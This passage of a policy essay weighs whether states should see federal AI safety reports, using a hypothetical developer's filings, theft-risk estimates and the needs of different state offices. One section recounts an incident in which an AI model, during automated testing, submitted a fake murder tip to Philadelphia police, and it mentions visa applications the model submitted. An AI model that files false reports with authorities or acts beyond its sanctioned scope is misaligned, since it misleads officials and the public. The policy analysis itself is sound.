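| The same, with Illinois accepting the federal summary | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| Federal agency only | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Federal agency, with 50 attorneys general opting in | 4 | 204 | 51 |

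The last row ties for the fewest filings but has by far the most copies. A company that cared mainly about paperwork would be happy with it, but its head of security might prefer to send 12 summaries to three offices.

Counting filings also overstates the work saved, because they don't all take the same amount of time. Suppose Larkspur needs 40 hours to write a summary and five hours to adapt it for each additional office. Sixteen summaries would take 220 hours a year and four would take 160. Filing each summary once would cut the number of filings by three-quarters but the work by only about a quarter, or 60 hours. These hours are guesses, but the states ask for much the same thing, so adapting a summary should take far less time than writing the first version.

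Answering the recipients' questions could easily take longer than writing the summaries. If each of four offices called after every summary, Larkspur would have to prepare for 16 conversations a year and keep its answers consistent. A single filing prevents this only if the states that read the report either ask no questions of their own or send them through the federal agency.

The count excludes many other documents, such as incident reports, which arrive irregularly, and the ownership statements that New York and Illinois require. Under H.R. 9925, a very large developer would send the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at least eight documents a year: four summaries, a registration statement, a redacted audit report and at least two reports responding to its verifier's assessments. Larkspur would write most of these even if no state had an AI law.

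### The case for giving states the report

State officials have mostly argued for the power to make their own rules, and only indirectly for access to federal reports. In November 2025, California Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote to congressional leaders to oppose adding preemption to the annual defense bill (California Attorney General, 2025). He argued that states had been able to respond "swiftly and effectively" to new technologies, and that a federal AI law should be "a floor, not a ceiling." He did not ask for federal filings, which California had little need of because it had just passed its own reporting law.

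Attorneys general from both parties have opposed preemption. Forty of them, including Republicans from Ohio, Tennessee, Arkansas, Utah and Virginia, urged Congress to drop the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to KSL's *AI regulation ban meets opposition from state attorneys general*. They called it "irresponsible" to stop the states from acting while Congress failed to act. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, later threatened to sue over President Trump's executive order on state AI laws. It also reports that attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia separately objected to the Federal Communications Commission's efforts to preempt those laws.

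If Congress preempts the state laws anyway, three reasons remain for letting states read the federal reports.

The first is emergency response. If someone attacks the data center near Peoria, or uses Larkspur's model to attack a water system, Illinois will have to deal with the results. This argument is strong for incident reports and weaker for a training-run report, most of which describes ordinary business. States also wouldn't necessarily be the ones to stop a dangerous model. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued in November 2025 that federal experts should have the power to plan for and respond to an imminent catastrophe. H.R. 9925 would give the Secretary of Commerce some of that power, but states might be slow to learn that the Secretary had used it, because the Secretary would have to publish a final order halting a model but not the provisional order that comes first.

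States also want the reports for enforcement, which attorneys general can't do much of without evidence. The sponsors of the federal framework accept this use in principle. Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an op-ed making their case, says attorneys general could receive reports and "take enforcement action when appropriate."

The third reason is that the federal agency might do nothing. Commerce might lack staff, or its leaders might be friendly with a developer. A second reader could notice that Larkspur had promised to fix its alarm by March but was still only promising a fix in June. State securities regulators bring many more cases than the SEC, so some states would plausibly be more active than Commerce.

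A state's ability to sue would be a limited check, however, because under both H.R. 9925 and the June draft that the Washington Examiner described, a federal lawsuit would put the state's on hold. A federal agency that wanted to protect a developer could therefore sue to stall the state's case, though a passive agency would not bother.

### The case against more copies

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan are the most prominent advocates of a single standard. "Risks created by AI don't stop at state lines," they wrote in an op-ed that DLA Piper quotes, adding that the most advanced systems are built in one state and used in all 50. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by his office, Obernolte promises developers "clear rules of the road."

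This is a reasonable argument for having one set of rules, but not for letting only one government read the results. If anything, it supports sharing them. If a model built in California can disable a water system in Ohio, Ohio has a reason to want information that it could never have collected under its own laws.

CSIS takes a position between the two sides. It expects a federal framework to reduce compliance costs, but it sees the states as test beds whose experiments should inform federal law. State deadlines and audit rules already differ enough to be worth comparing. But a state can learn little from its own experiment if only a federal agency has the reports.

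The duplicated work seems a weak objection to sharing. By the estimate above, Larkspur would save about a week and a half of one person's time each year, and it would still save that time if states could read the federal copy. The objection is stronger against state rules that differ in substance, for example if one state counted stolen weights as an incident only when someone got hurt and another counted every theft.

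Theft is the stronger objection. If each state office had a 1 percent chance of having the report stolen in a given year, the chance of a theft from at least one of three offices would be about 3 percent. With 50 offices, it would be about 40 percent. The 1 percent is invented, and the calculation assumes that thefts are independent. Thieves would look for the weakest office, which makes 50 copies riskier than the figure suggests. The IRS's inspections of state tax agencies suggest that several offices would have weak security.

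State copies add the most risk when Larkspur, which holds the original, and Commerce, which also has a copy, protect theirs well. If a foreign intelligence service is already inside Larkspur's network, it can read about the alarm there and doesn't need to break into an office in Springfield.

Sharing the report more widely could also make it less specific. A company that expected 50 attorneys general to read about its alarm would be tempted to write that it "maintains monitoring consistent with industry practice," and Commerce would not learn about the gap either. Federal officials seem aware of this general problem. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on a software vendor's news page, reports that the Super Intelligence Force has urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents. Such federal leniency would not bind a state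 attorney general, so it would not replace a limit on how states use the reports.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

One incident gives some idea of what a local authority gains from being told. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its Claude Haiku 4.5 model invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips. Claude filled out the form as someone who might know about one of the killings.

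The police learned of this on October 7, when Anthropic told them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28, shut down the testing process responsible and added a check for future tests. Anthropic met the police on October 8. The department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

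Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and nine more to report it. Under a rule requiring a report within 72 hours of discovery, the police would have heard by October 1, six days earlier than they did. A reporting law can shorten the delay after discovery, but noticing a tip sooner requires better monitoring inside the company.

The notice let the police find out whether the tip had done any harm. They searched their records and found that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They also saw no sign that anyone had breached their systems. Before the notice, they had no reason to check. If the spam filter had missed the tip, detectives might have spent the summer following it, or raised a family's hopes, and an earlier notice would have been very useful.

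The police needed to know only the date, the website, what the model had written, and that no witness had written it. Larkspur's report contains nothing of that kind. The police would have had no use for information about the size of Anthropic's clusters or the security of its weights.

None of the six rules would have reliably produced the notice. The model misled the police, not its developer, nobody was injured, and the tip did not come close to threatening the mass casualties that the laws call catastrophic. Claude Haiku is also Anthropic's smallest line of models, so this one may well have used fewer than 10^26 operations. Even if Anthropic had filed a federal report, H.R. 9925 would have offered it only to Pennsylvania's attorney general, who would then have had to decide to contact the city's homicide detectives.

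Anthropic told the police directly on a Wednesday. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the State Department on the Thursday about the visa applications Claude had submitted. In this case, a city department heard before a federal one. For incidents like this, a duty to tell the owner of the affected system would do more good than another copy of a federal filing.

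Publication would not have been a substitute. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases at federal, state and local agencies but names none of the organizations, partly because they asked not to be named and partly to avoid exposing flaws in their systems. A police officer who read it could not have recognized their own department's website. A yearly federal summary with the names removed would have the same problem.

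This is one minor incident, but it suggests that a local office benefits most from a quick, specific message, and that the office may be one no drafter would list as a recipient.

### Which parts each state office needs

An emergency manager in Illinois needs the address of Larkspur's data center and somebody to call there. The power figure might help when a heat wave strains the grid, but the utility that sells Larkspur 300 megawatts already knows it. The manager also needs the name of the faulty pump software and the date a repair will be available, both from the misuse tests. A one-page notice could hold all of this, but it would have to name the software. A warning that "some water systems may be at risk" would not tell a water utility whether its own system was affected.

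Public health officials might want to know that the model can help with dangerous viruses, so that they can watch for unusual outbreaks. They don't need to know which two steps it helped with, and that detail should reach as few people as possible.

State police need the full account of weight security only if someone steals the weights. They would then want to know who could copy the files and which storage system the alarm didn't cover. It is dangerous for them to keep the account before a theft, so Commerce could hold it and release the relevant pages once investigators had a case.

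Legislators mostly need to know about trends, for example that computation had tripled in a year or that three developers' models could now find flaws in industrial software. Totals and general findings are enough for that. H.R. 9925 would also require developers to publish the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments, with redactions, when they released a model, so a legislator could read a version of Larkspur's test results without any sharing program. The quarterly summaries would add information about the risks from models that the company uses internally.

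An attorney general is the hardest official to satisfy with a summary. A summary of when Larkspur filed, who signed, and what it claimed in general terms is enough to decide whether to investigate. But to prove that the company lied about the 11 flaws, the attorney general needs the exact sentence and must be able to show it to a judge. The state could request that page after opening a case, so it would not need every page of every report in advance. Commerce would have to answer such requests by a deadline. Otherwise, it could block state suits by not responding, even when its own inaction had made those suits necessary.

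If Larkspur writes the summary, it will probably leave out the alarm. ARI complained that California's SB 53 gives the state no systematic way to check what companies claim, and leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A federal official or a licensed verifier would write a more trustworthy summary than the company.

To check on the federal agency itself, a state needs a record of what the agency did, which none of the five parts contains. H.R. 9925 requires the Under Secretary to review every report a developer files, but not to tell the states when the review happened or what came of it. A simple log would show when each report arrived, when someone reviewed it, and whether the agency asked questions or took action. It would contain almost nothing worth stealing. If the log showed that Larkspur's report had gone unreviewed since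 January, Illinois would know to contact the agency without having seen anything about the alarm.
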